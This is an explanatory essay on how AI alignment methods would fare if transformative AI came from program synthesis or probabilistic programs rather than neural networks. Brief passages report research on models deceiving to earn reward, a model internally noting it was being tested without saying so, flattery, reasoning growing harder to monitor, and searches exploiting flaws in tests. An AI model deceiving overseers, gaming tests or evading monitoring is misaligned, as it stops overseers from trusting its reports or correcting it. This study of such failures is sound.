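# Alignment if transformative AI does not come from neural networks

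## What would count as a non-neural route, and what alignment rests on now

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers and users intend. It is narrower than safety, because a developer might prevent harm by locking a dangerous system inside a secure computer without aligning it.

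Transformative AI may not consist of neural networks, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, though most people who work on alignment study them and assume it will. Researchers are also building systems that write programs, reason with explicit probabilities, or rely on search and logic, and some expect these to replace neural networks or be combined with them. AI researchers would call either outcome a change of paradigm. A paradigm here means a family of AI methods that share a way of storing and acquiring knowledge.

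### Networks, rules and mixtures

A neural network is a model that stores its knowledge in many numerical weights. Cotra's *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* gives a tiny example with ten weights, in which three inputs feed two intermediate values, called activations, which feed two outputs. To get an activation, the computer multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. With inputs 1, 2 and 3 and weights 0.5, −1 and 1, the sum is 0.5 − 2 + 3 = 1.5, so the activation is 1.5. With the same inputs and weights 1, 0 and −1, the sum is −2, so the activation is 0. A large network repeats these steps through dozens or hundreds of layers. By 2021 the largest had hundreds of billions of weights, none of them labeled with its purpose.

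Gradient descent is the usual way to set the weights. The developer starts with random ones and measures the network's error, L, on some examples. For each weight w, the computer then works out how much L would change if w rose slightly and every other weight stayed put. That quantity is the derivative ∂L/∂w. Every weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

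Here η sets the step size. Deep learning means training networks with many layers on large amounts of data, in practice by repeating this update many times. As Cotra points out, the programmer needs to know very little about what the finished solution will look like. That is much of deep learning's appeal and also the root of the alignment worry, since nobody wrote down what the network ends up doing.

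Symbolic AI stores knowledge as explicit rules, logic or code. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes one of the longest-running attempts, Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat began in 1984. Lenat's team wrote out common-sense statements in a formal language, such as that a daughter is a child, that people love their children, and that seeing someone you love makes you smile. A separate program, the inference engine, combined these statements to conclude that seeing your child would make you smile. Cyc now holds more than 25 million of them. Anyone who doubts a conclusion can trace it to the rules behind it and see where a rule is wrong. For example, the rule that people love their children is not true of everyone.

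Many systems are hybrids that need both neural networks and explicit programs, models or search. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, far too many for any computer to examine, so Google's AlphaGo used neural networks to pick out promising moves and an explicit search to look ahead through them. Stockfish, which Scientific American calls the best chess program today, also combines a neural network with a tree of allowable moves.

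### Where the knowledge sits and where it came from

The word "non-neural" conflates what a finished system's knowledge is stored in with how the system was found. On Cotra's account, every machine-learning method needs a space of candidate programs, a set of examples with a way to score performance on them, and a procedure for searching the space. Deep learning uses neural networks as the candidates and gradient descent as the search procedure. A rival method could change either one and keep the other.

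Cotra's example of noughts and crosses shows that a system can be learned without being a neural network. A programmer could list every possible strategy for the game, play them all against each other and keep the winner. This uses no network and no gradient, but the winning strategy is still learned because nobody designed it. A developer could also improve a neural network without gradients, by changing its weights at random and keeping whatever change helps, though Cotra notes that this takes too much computation with billions of weights.

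The table places some harder cases.

| System | What holds its knowledge | How the knowledge got there |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Weights | Gradient descent, first on human text and then on feedback |
| AlphaGo | Weights, plus an explicit search over legal moves | Gradient descent for the weights; programmers wrote the search |
| Program that a language model wrote and that now runs without it | Code | A neural network wrote it |
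| Expert system, which applies specialists' if–then rules | Rules | People wrote them by hand |
| Brain emulation, a simulation of one particular brain | Strengths of connections between simulated neurons | Engineers copied them from a scan of the brain |
| Yann LeCun's world models, which predict how a scene will unfold | Weights | Gradient descent, largely on video instead of language |

LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is a well-known critic of the idea that language models will lead to human-level AI. His proposed replacement is still a neural network, trained on different data, and he has called attempts to combine networks with symbolic methods "incompatible" with the way networks learn. His criticism is therefore not a case against neural networks, though people sometimes take it for one. A brain emulation is hard to classify for a different reason. It stores knowledge much as a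 neural network does, but it didn't get that knowledge from training by a developer.

Programs written by language models are the case most likely to matter in practice, because enormous numbers of them already exist. A related system, the Program-Aided Language model, turns a question into Python code, runs the code, and has the language model translate the result back into words. It is a hybrid, because the network stays involved throughout. If the network is used only to write the program, an engineer can read everything in the finished system, but the program may still contain mistakes or unwanted purposes from the network's output. For alignment, how a system is stored largely determines which tools can inspect it, while its origin determines how much of its behaviour any person deliberately chose.

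### Why the field studies neural networks

Much early writing on alignment, including Nick Bostrom's in 2014, treated the problem in terms of symbolic AI or older kinds of machine learning. Around 2016, the emphasis moved toward newer machine learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) recast part of the subject as preventing accidents in machine-learning systems and listed five practical research problems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), until then known for more abstract theory, opened a second line of work. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* set out the premise of that work, which was that future general-purpose AI might plausibly share many qualities with the machine learning of the day.

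Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, gave the fullest argument for this choice in November 2016. He used "prosaic AGI" to mean artificial general intelligence that can replicate human behaviour and that people build without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He thought the most likely way to make one superhuman was reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does. To show the danger, he imagined an automated company trained this way to maximise profit. It might sell cheaper widgets than its human competitors, but it might also extort rivals and manipulate governments. Nobody knew how to turn its owners' real wishes into a reward.

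Christiano claimed only that the chance of prosaic AGI was above 10%, not that it was the probable outcome. The case for working on it first rested on three other points. Researchers could start at once, because the alignment proposals of the time depended little on a network's architecture or similar details. Prosaic AGI was also more likely if powerful AI came soon, and Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps ten times more if AI arrived within 15 years than if it arrived later. Finally, any other kind of AI would probably use many of the same techniques, so the work would carry over.

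One step in the argument is a calculation. If each possible kind of AI needs a completely different approach to alignment, and researchers put all their effort into the likeliest kind, which has probability p, then on average a share p of their effort will go to the kind that arrives. Knowing the answer beforehand would therefore speed them up by a factor of at most 1/p, or fourfold if p is 25%. That is a modest drawback to starting early. But the figure is an average across all outcomes. If a different kind of AI arrives, the effort helps only as far as the techniques carry over to it. Christiano asserted that they would carry over but did not show it for any particular alternative.

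Some researchers, especially at MIRI, objected that nobody could align a prosaic system and that people must first understand intelligence much more deeply. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that every possible solution fails. If the pessimists were right, the world would need to know early, because it would have to rely on agreements among developers to avoid disaster.

Deep learning's later success made the choice look even better. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) could restate the problem directly for pretrained deep models, which first learn from a large body of data and which developers then adjust towards particular goals. They warned that such models might learn to deceive in order to earn reward, and might form goals of their own that extend beyond the situations in their training.

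### What current methods take for granted

The *Alignment* research page from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, separates alignment training from evaluation and oversight. The methods under both headings make different assumptions about the system they apply to.

Training begins with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict enormous amounts of human writing. Developers do this mainly to make the model capable, but it also gives the model a working knowledge of what people want, forbid and find rude. Pretraining requires human text but not, in principle, a neural network, although nothing else has yet learned from text on that scale. LeCun's world models would largely lack this knowledge despite being neural.

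Developers then train the model on people's judgements of its answers, or on written principles. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* includes several experiments with written principles. *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), for example, reports training older Claude models on documents about the company's statement of how Claude should act. Developers could use human ratings to train almost any system that learns from a score, but written principles require a system that already understands prose. An expert system needs neither kind of training, because an engineer can change its behaviour by editing a rule.

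Reading activations is the only method here that strictly requires a neural network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a translator for activations built from two copies of the language model under study. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Training does not directly reward descriptions for being readable or faithful, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool found cases where the model had internally represented that it was being tested but its output did not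 mention this. The method also requires the network to be a language model, because a copy of a network trained only on video, for example, could not put its activations into words.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. This assumes that the system thinks in human language. Neural networks don't necessarily do that, and even language models may be ceasing to. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

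Behavioural tests assume the least about how a system works. A tester puts the system into a situation and watches what it does, so the tests can be applied to anything with inputs and outputs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used public tests of this kind to measure ten faults, including deception and flattery of the user. They then had AI agents devise training to reduce those faults. The best methods also worked in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers. The measurements could in principle carry over to a non-neural system that converses, but the fixes would be harder to transfer because they consisted of further training.

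### How well the methods work on neural networks

Judging whether another paradigm would be easier or harder to align requires a comparison with how well alignment works on current language models, and the evidence on that is mixed. evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, judged most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. Lindsey, who leads interpretability work at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* is more hopeful about some methods. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. But training directly on cases like those in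 the test improved the test score without making any difference in separate audits, which is the pattern Lindsey describes.

Interpretability, the degree to which people can find out how a system reaches its outputs, has also fallen short of earlier hopes. Lindsey's team long aimed to fully explain the mechanisms inside a network, but has now shifted towards work that can help within 6 to 18 months. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith described a similar shift away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind.

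Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains the most thorough public argument that a leading developer's models are safe enough. Anthropic concluded that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. One of the eight main claims in its case is that undetected, severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments on training processes that researchers had deliberately made adversarial, an analysis of how it trained the models in question, and its tests of them. It also concedes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that dangerous abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as models grow.

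METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was light and based solely on the internal version of the report, so it tests the company's reasoning more than the models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but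 did neither.

People cannot rely on limited capability to protect them from a transformative system, whatever its paradigm. Anthropic's first reason for confidence is experience with similar earlier models, which developers would initially lack for a system from a new paradigm.

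## Systems that learn by writing programs

Program synthesis means automatically finding a program that fits given examples or meets a given specification. It can store knowledge in code instead of weights, and learn by searching through possible programs instead of by gradient descent. *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) says that deep learning needs a great deal of data, while program synthesis can learn from very few examples, but the number of programs it may have to consider explodes as the programs get longer.

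François Chollet also created ARC-AGI, the set of puzzles that researchers often use to test such systems. As Chollet, Knoop and colleagues explain in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, typically three, made up of a "before" and an "after". The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first into the second and apply it to a new grid in at most two attempts. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell takes one of ten colours. Every puzzle has its own rule, but the rules draw only on ideas that children usually have before the age of four, such as objects and simple counting. People can solve the puzzles without training, and each puzzle in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, was solved by at least two members of the public.

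### From examples to a program

Suppose the hidden rule in one puzzle is to keep the largest shape, mirror it and paint it red. The synthesiser starts with the example pairs and a small programming language that people designed for such puzzles. The language's basic operations, or primitives, might include "keep the largest shape", "mirror", "rotate" and "paint red". The synthesiser combines these into programs, runs each one on the "before" grids and compares the output with the "after" grids. The program "rotate, paint red" gets many cells wrong, but "keep the largest shape, mirror, paint red" gets them all right, so the synthesiser runs it on the new grid and submits the result.

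Usually several programs fit. One that always fits simply lists the correct "after" grids cell by cell, and it is useless on a new grid. The system therefore needs a score that favours accuracy and penalises length. The usual one follows the principle of minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978:

score = L(program) + L(errors)

L(program) is the number of bits needed to write the program down, and L(errors) is the number needed to list the corrections that would turn its output into the right answer. The system chooses the program with the lowest total.

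With 50 primitives to choose from, naming one takes log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits. On a grid of 10 by 10 cells, correcting one cell takes about 9.8 bits: 6.6 to say which cell is wrong and 3.2 to say which of the nine other colours it should have. These figures leave out the few bits that say how many primitives or corrections follow. A program of two primitives that leaves three cells wrong scores 11.3 + 29.4 = 40.7. A program of five primitives that leaves none wrong scores 28.2, which is lower and therefore better. Listing the whole grid takes about 332 bits. With three example pairs, listing the grids takes nearly 1,000 bits, but the five-primitive program still takes 28.2 because the same rule covers all three.

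This score has an exact meaning in terms of probability. Imagine that someone writes programs by tossing a coin for each bit. The chance of hitting on one particular program of L bits is 2^−L, so every extra bit halves it. (For these chances to add up to no more than one, no complete program may be the beginning of another.) Take 2^−L as the prior, meaning the probability of a program before anyone looks at the examples. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability after the examples have come in:

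P(program | examples) ∝ P(program) × P(examples | program)

Corrections follow the same rule as programs, so a set of corrections that takes E bits has probability 2^−E. The right-hand side becomes 2^−L × 2^−E = 2^−(L+E). The program with the lowest score is therefore the most probable. In the example above, the 12.5-bit gap makes the five-primitive program almost 6,000 times as probable as the other program.

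Ray Solomonoff studied the ideal version of this idea in the 1960s. He proved that a predictor which weighted every possible program in this way would eventually predict any sequence that a computer can generate. No computer can carry out the full calculation, so a working system has to use a limited language and search only some of its programs. The choice of language strongly affects the prior, because a rule that takes one primitive in one language may take twenty in another. By choosing the primitives, designers build in assumptions about which explanations are simple.

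A system that prefers short descriptions can be symbolic or neural. *MADIL* (Ferré, 2025) applies this preference to program synthesis for ARC puzzles. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) applies it to a neural network with only 76,000 weights. The network, CompressARC, starts from random weights on each puzzle and uses gradient descent to find a compact description of that puzzle alone. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI.

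### What the search costs

The score identifies a good program once the search has found it, but finding it is the hard part. With 50 primitives, each additional step multiplies the number of possible programs by 50, so there are 50⁵ ≈ 312 million programs of length 5 and 50¹⁰ ≈ 10¹⁷ of length 10. A computer that tested a million programs a second would take about five minutes to test every program of length 5 and about 3,100 years to test every program of length 10.

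Brute-force search did surprisingly well on the first set of ARC puzzles. Knoop and Chollet report that it won the first ARC contest, in 2020, with a score of 19%, that refined versions later reached 36%, and that several brute-force programs together could solve nearly half of the puzzles. Chollet and colleagues made the second version of ARC harder partly for this reason, and removed the puzzles that brute force could solve.

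Letting a language model propose the programs helps but does not solve the problem. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples, scoring 43%. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of programs doubled. Knoop and Chollet estimated that beating the benchmark this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle.

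### Four ways to shrink the search

The work of searching for a program grows roughly as breadth^depth, where depth is the program's length and breadth is the number of plausible choices at each step. Every remedy reduces breadth, reduces depth, or avoids searching the whole space.

Types are the oldest of these methods. A type specifies what kind of input an operation accepts and what kind of output it returns. "Count the shapes" returns a number and "rotate" needs a grid, so the system never has to test a program that rotates a count. If types leave 10 legal choices out of 50 at each step, the number of ten-step programs falls from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁰, and the search time on the same computer falls from 3,100 years to under three hours.

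A learned library lowers the depth. The best-known system that learns one is DreamCoder. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) built it because earlier systems nearly always needed both a hand-designed language and a hand-designed search. It works through a set of training tasks in a repeating three-phase cycle.

In the wake phase, the system uses its current library of operations to search for a program ρ that solves each task x. It tries to find the program that maximizes P(x | ρ) × P(ρ | library). The first factor is 1 if the program reproduces the examples and 0 otherwise. The second is larger for programs that are short when written with the current library. The system keeps the five most probable solutions to each task.

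In the abstraction phase, DreamCoder looks for fragments that recur in those solutions and turns them into new operations. It again chooses them by description length, which here is the length of the library plus the length of all the solutions rewritten with it. If the same fragment of four primitives appears in ten programs, writing it out each time takes 40 primitives, while defining it once and calling it ten times takes about 14. DreamCoder also finds fragments that do the same thing but are written differently, which requires comparing possible rewritings of the code. In one example there were about 10¹⁴ rewritings, and storing them compactly cut the computation from centuries to minutes.

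In the dreaming phase, the system trains a neural network to guess from a task's examples which operations its solution will probably use. Some of the training tasks are ones the system has already solved. For others, it writes a random program from the library, runs it to produce examples, and trains the network to recover the program from them. The network narrows the next search because the system tries the likely operations first.

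DreamCoder built a library of about 20 operations while working on 109 list-processing tasks. One operation finds the nth largest number, using simpler operations that the system had learned earlier. After six rounds, DreamCoder could sort a list with five function calls by taking the largest number, then the second largest, and so on. It found this program in under ten minutes. Written in the original primitives, the same program has 32 calls, and brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find it.

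An evolutionary system keeps a population of imperfect programs, randomly changes them, combines some, and discards those that score worst, without trying to cover the whole space of programs. This requires a score that gives partial credit. A score that includes the length of the errors can distinguish a program with three wrong cells from one with thirty, whereas an all-or-nothing test gives both zero. The population can still get stuck on a program that no small change improves.

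DreamCoder used a small network for neural guidance, the last remedy, but newer systems use language models that write whole programs. Researchers often combine this guidance with evolutionary search. Chollet and colleagues describe two such entries to the 2025 ARC contest. Jeremy Berman's system evolved instructions in ordinary language, and Eric Pang's evolved Python programs while building up a library, much as DreamCoder does. Both systems generated many candidate solutions, checked them against the task's examples and used the results to write better ones.

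DreamCoder is a hybrid, since in practice it needs its neural network to find programs. It is also far from generally capable. Ellis and colleagues applied it to eight domains, including drawing, building with blocks and the laws of physics, but people supplied the training tasks and the starting operations. The system did not have to select its own learning problems or handle input as unstructured as a conversation.

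### How far a system gets without a network

AlexNot, a program synthesiser from 2026, deliberately leaves out neural networks. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger wanted to find out what deep learning lacks by seeing how much a system could do without it. AlexNot looks for the program that best compresses a puzzle's examples. It searches by evolution, and hand-written pattern-matchers suggest promising operations, a job DreamCoder gives to a neural network. It also keeps a range of plausible programs with approximate probabilities, so it outputs alternatives as well as a best answer. A person can read every step. Claude models, which are neural networks, helped with the code and the research.

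AlexNot solved 13.33% of the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger compare this with the top three entries in the 2025 contest, whose scores ranged from 12.64% to 24.03%. The winner, a neural system called NVARC, cost $0.20 per puzzle, over 5,000 times as much.

These scores are only loosely comparable because they come from different sets of puzzles. Anyone can study the public evaluation set while building a system. The contest organisers keep 120 semi-private puzzles for the leaderboard during the contest, and companies whose models have taken the test may have seen them. Another 120 private puzzles, which no outsider sees, decide the final ranking. NVARC's 24.03% is a private score. A system with hand-written pattern-matchers could easily do better on puzzles its designers could see.

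Case and Danger also combined the two systems, since AlexNot runs on all 240 hidden puzzles in under five minutes and leaves nearly all the contest's computing time for NVARC. The combination scored 31.53% on the leaderboard of Kaggle, the website that hosts the contest. That is 7.5 points above NVARC's private score, but part of the difference may arise because the two scores come from different puzzles. The result still suggests that the two systems solve partly different puzzles, as one would expect if explicit search is good at exact rules and networks are good at recognising shapes.

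Neural systems have since scored much higher. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from earlier in 2026, scored 72.08% on the semi-private set at $2.74 per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest, whose results came out on December 4, with 91.25% on the private set, and that four teams passed the organisers' 85% threshold for the grand prize. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, in which language-model agents write and test programs. The entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard.

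| System | Puzzles | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Public evaluation | 13.33% | $0.000035 per puzzle |
| NVARC | Private | 24.03% | $0.20 per puzzle |
| AlexNot with NVARC | Kaggle leaderboard | 31.53% | Within contest limits |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high effort | Semi-private | 72.08% | $2.74 per puzzle |
| Frieder's agents | Kaggle leaderboard | 87.22% | Four GPUs for twelve hours in total |
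| Yi-Chia Chen's system | Private | 91.25% | Within contest limits |

AlexNot's remaining advantage is price. Claude Opus 4.8 solves five to six times as many puzzles, at about 78,000 times the cost per puzzle. But a low price is little help on puzzles a system cannot solve, and small networks are improving too. Faisal mentions one with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, slightly more than AlexNot and NVARC together.

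Case and Danger do not think AI should return to purely symbolic methods, and they call AlexNot a proof of concept. They did show that its approach works on more than coloured grids. A variant, AlexNot-ODE, takes sparse, noisy measurements over time and recovers the differential equations behind them, with examples from physics, the life sciences and business. Both versions work on problems whose rules a person could write down in a few lines. Nobody has shown that such a search could find a program for understanding a paragraph of English, a task that may have no short description.

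### Ndea's unpublished method

Chollet and Mike Knoop, who started the ARC Prize, founded the company Ndea in 2024 to merge deep learning with program synthesis. *Ndea*, a profile by the start-up backer Y Combinator, lists a team of 15 and describes the company's goal as artificial general intelligence that can make scientific discoveries. Chollet calls the learning method "symbolic descent". The profile does not mention the term or include any algorithm, experiment or benchmark score.

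The name suggests a counterpart to gradient descent that improves programs instead of weights. That would be a large advance if it worked, because gradient descent relies on small changes having small effects, and programs lack that property. For example, no operation lies halfway between "mirror" and "rotate", and swapping one for the other may change every cell. A symbolic method therefore needs another way to tell which edit will help. DreamCoder trains a network to predict this, and AlexNot relies on evolution and hand-written hints.

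Chollet's record of predicting which methods will work is mixed. He predicted that program synthesis would win the first ARC contest, and it did. In 2024 he argued that deep learning on its own could not adapt to even slightly unfamiliar problems, and that scaling it up would not change this. Language models have since solved most of the puzzles he designed to demonstrate this limit. His defenders can point out that the models now reason at length before answering, and that many of the best systems write and test programs while solving a puzzle. Ndea shows that some prominent researchers are pursuing a hybrid of deep learning and program synthesis, but it is not yet evidence that their hybrid works.

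### When language models write the programs

The most capable program synthesisers today are built around language models. Frieder's entry uses an openly available model with 176 billion weights, compressed to fit the contest's hardware. For each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, several agents write and test programs in separate workspaces, and a further step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Four graphics processors running for twelve hours provide 12 processor-minutes for each of the 240 puzzles. That is far more than AlexNot uses, but the entry makes nowhere near 100 million attempts, because a model trained on a great deal of code starts close to a sensible program. Frieder credits the result to many complementary design and training choices rather than any single one, so the score does not show how much writing programs contributes.

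ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, shows that contribution more clearly. It replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built software called Schema to help language models play these games. The model decides which parts of the screen are objects, writes the game's rules as a program, and checks the program against everything that has happened so far. It then plans its moves by running the program, and rewrites it when a prediction fails. On the public games, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 13% alone and 95% with Schema, and a pair of Claude models reached 99% with Schema. The models' weights did not change. But Schema reran games that had gone badly, with a stronger setting or model, so some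 of the gain came from extra attempts.

A few weeks later, a language model did something similar without being required to. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, writing the mechanics as logical rules and tracking the state of play in its own shorthand. It scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its notes, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its internal reasoning between moves. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs explicit models of the world, found this "*extraordinarily* vindicating". But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) added that nobody outside OpenAI knew much about how the system worked, and that the key question was how robust the ability is.

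Schema is easier to inspect than Astra because its rules are a program, which an engineer can run to see exactly what it predicts. Astra's shorthand notes have no effect until the network reads them, and the large gap between Astra's two scores indicates that much of what it used was not in the notes.

Outside puzzles and games, people often want the program itself. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses language models in an evolutionary search. The models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous method, which dated from 1969. It also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google has put the rule into use, and it is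 ordinary code that runs without a language model.

Such hybrids come much closer to general capability than DreamCoder or AlexNot, because the language model brings knowledge of nearly every subject that people write about. They are limited mainly by the need for a test to check their answers. Chollet and colleagues argue that current reasoning systems can reliably automate a task if the model's training covered the necessary knowledge and the answers can be checked. Matrix multiplication meets both conditions. Running a company well only partly meets the second, because no quick automatic test can distinguish a good strategy from a bad one. Even when a test exists, a search can find programs that exploit its flaws. Checking many candidates also costs money. Chollet and colleagues confirmed that one system for refining answers raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while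 the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31.

In all these hybrids, the general ability stays in the weights, and the code covers one puzzle, game or job at a time. In a largely non-neural system, the code would need to accumulate until it provided most of the ability, as DreamCoder's library did for list problems. Case and Danger sketch a way to get there, in which a language model combined with methods like DreamCoder's and AlexNot's gradually converts itself into a hybrid. They have not built it, and people might find a library of that size much harder to read than a sorting program with five calls.

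## Systems that reason with explicit probabilities

A program for an ARC puzzle gives the same output every time it runs on the same grid, whereas a probabilistic program includes random choices, so it can model less predictable situations. It describes how data could have arisen by chance, which lets a computer work back from the data to their likely causes. For example, a program about coughs might first choose at random whether an imaginary patient has a cold, flu or neither, and then choose symptoms at rates that depend on the illness. Running the program generates imaginary patients, and inference uses the same program to work out the probability of each illness given a real patient's cough.

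*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a 2026 survey, traces the approach to Church, a programming language from 2008 that could express complex stories of this kind with a few basic constructs. Statisticians now write similar programs in languages such as Stan and PyMC.

### A coin of unknown bias

A very short probabilistic program describes three tosses of a coin that may be unfair:

1. Choose a number p at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
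2. Toss the coin three times, with probability p of heads each time.

Suppose all three tosses come up heads. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior for p:

posterior(p) = prior(p) × likelihood(p) / marginal likelihood

The prior is uniform, so it equals 1 for every p. The likelihood is the chance of three heads if the bias is p, which is p³. The marginal likelihood is the chance of three heads before anyone knows p, so it is the average of p³ over all possible values:

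∫₀¹ p³ dp = 1/4

The posterior is therefore 4p³, and its mean is

∫₀¹ p × 4p³ dp = 4/5 = 0.8

The program gives the next toss an 80% chance of heads, whereas simply counting past results would give 100%. The posterior also shows how much doubt remains about whether the coin favours heads, giving that a probability of 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%.

The marginal likelihood also provides a way to compare whole programs. A program that assumes a fair coin gives three heads a probability of 1/8. If the two programs were equally plausible beforehand, the one with unknown bias is twice as probable after the tosses. Had the tosses come up heads, heads, tails, its marginal likelihood would have been 1/12, and the fair-coin program would have been more probable. The more flexible program spreads its probability over more kinds of coin, so it ends up less probable than a simpler program that explains the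 data just as well. This penalizes complexity, as counting a program's length in bits does.

### Why computers have to approximate

The coin has only one unknown, and its integral can be solved in a line of algebra. Richer models rarely have such a solution, so a computer would have to add up the probabilities of all the combinations of hidden causes. As in program synthesis, the number of combinations grows exponentially. Ten unknowns with 100 possible values each have 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ combinations. If the hypotheses are themselves programs, there are infinitely many.

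Monte Carlo methods replace the full sum with a random sample. For the coin, the computer draws values of p from the prior, say 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and weights each by its likelihood, p³. The average weight is 0.245, close to the true marginal likelihood of 0.25, and the weighted average of the draws is 0.79, close to the true mean of 0.8. More draws would usually bring both estimates closer.

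Random draws work badly when there are many unknowns, because nearly all the draws explain the data poorly and get almost no weight. Sequential Monte Carlo deals with this by bringing in the data gradually. After each step, the computer drops poor draws, copies good ones and varies the copies slightly. When the hypotheses are programs, another remedy is to have a language model propose them and then weight the proposals, as *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) describes.

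Variational inference, the main alternative to sampling, looks for the closest match to the posterior within a simpler family of distributions, often one that treats the unknowns as independent. *Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents* (2026) points out that assuming independence makes the calculation feasible but loses the connections between unknowns. For example, ruling out flu should make a cold a more likely explanation of a cough, but an approximation that treats the two illnesses as independent misses this. The probability a system reports may therefore differ from what Bayes' rule would give, even if its model of the world is right.

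### Learning a character from one example

*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) used a probabilistic program to learn handwritten characters. The system, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), treats a character as a procedure for drawing it. The program chooses how many pen strokes the character has, builds each stroke from smaller movements, and decides where each stroke starts relative to the others. To produce a handwritten copy, it adds some wobble to the strokes and turns the result into an image.

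BPL used images of characters from 30 alphabets, and recordings of people drawing them, to learn which movements and combinations are common. Given an image of a new character, it searches for the drawing procedures most likely to have produced it. Fast methods generate candidates, and a slower search refines the best ones. The handful that remain approximate the full posterior.

Lake and his co-authors tested whether BPL could use one image of an unfamiliar character to find the same character among 20 from that alphabet. It made fewer errors than people did. They also asked people to tell BPL's drawings of new characters from human ones, and the judges were right only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

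Neural networks later caught up on the matching task, as the table of error rates shows. In *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*, Polis and Ilin (2021) trained a network that compares the parts of two images.

| | Trained on 30 alphabets | Trained on 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | Not applicable |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Simple image network, 2015 | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Polis and Ilin's network | 2.5% | 21% |
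| The same network, with rotated characters added to its training | 1.75% | 4.9% |

Polis and Ilin's network, trained on 30 alphabets, made no errors when it could also use the fact that no two test images showed the same character. When the network was trained on only five alphabets, BPL kept a large advantage until the training also included rotated copies of the images.

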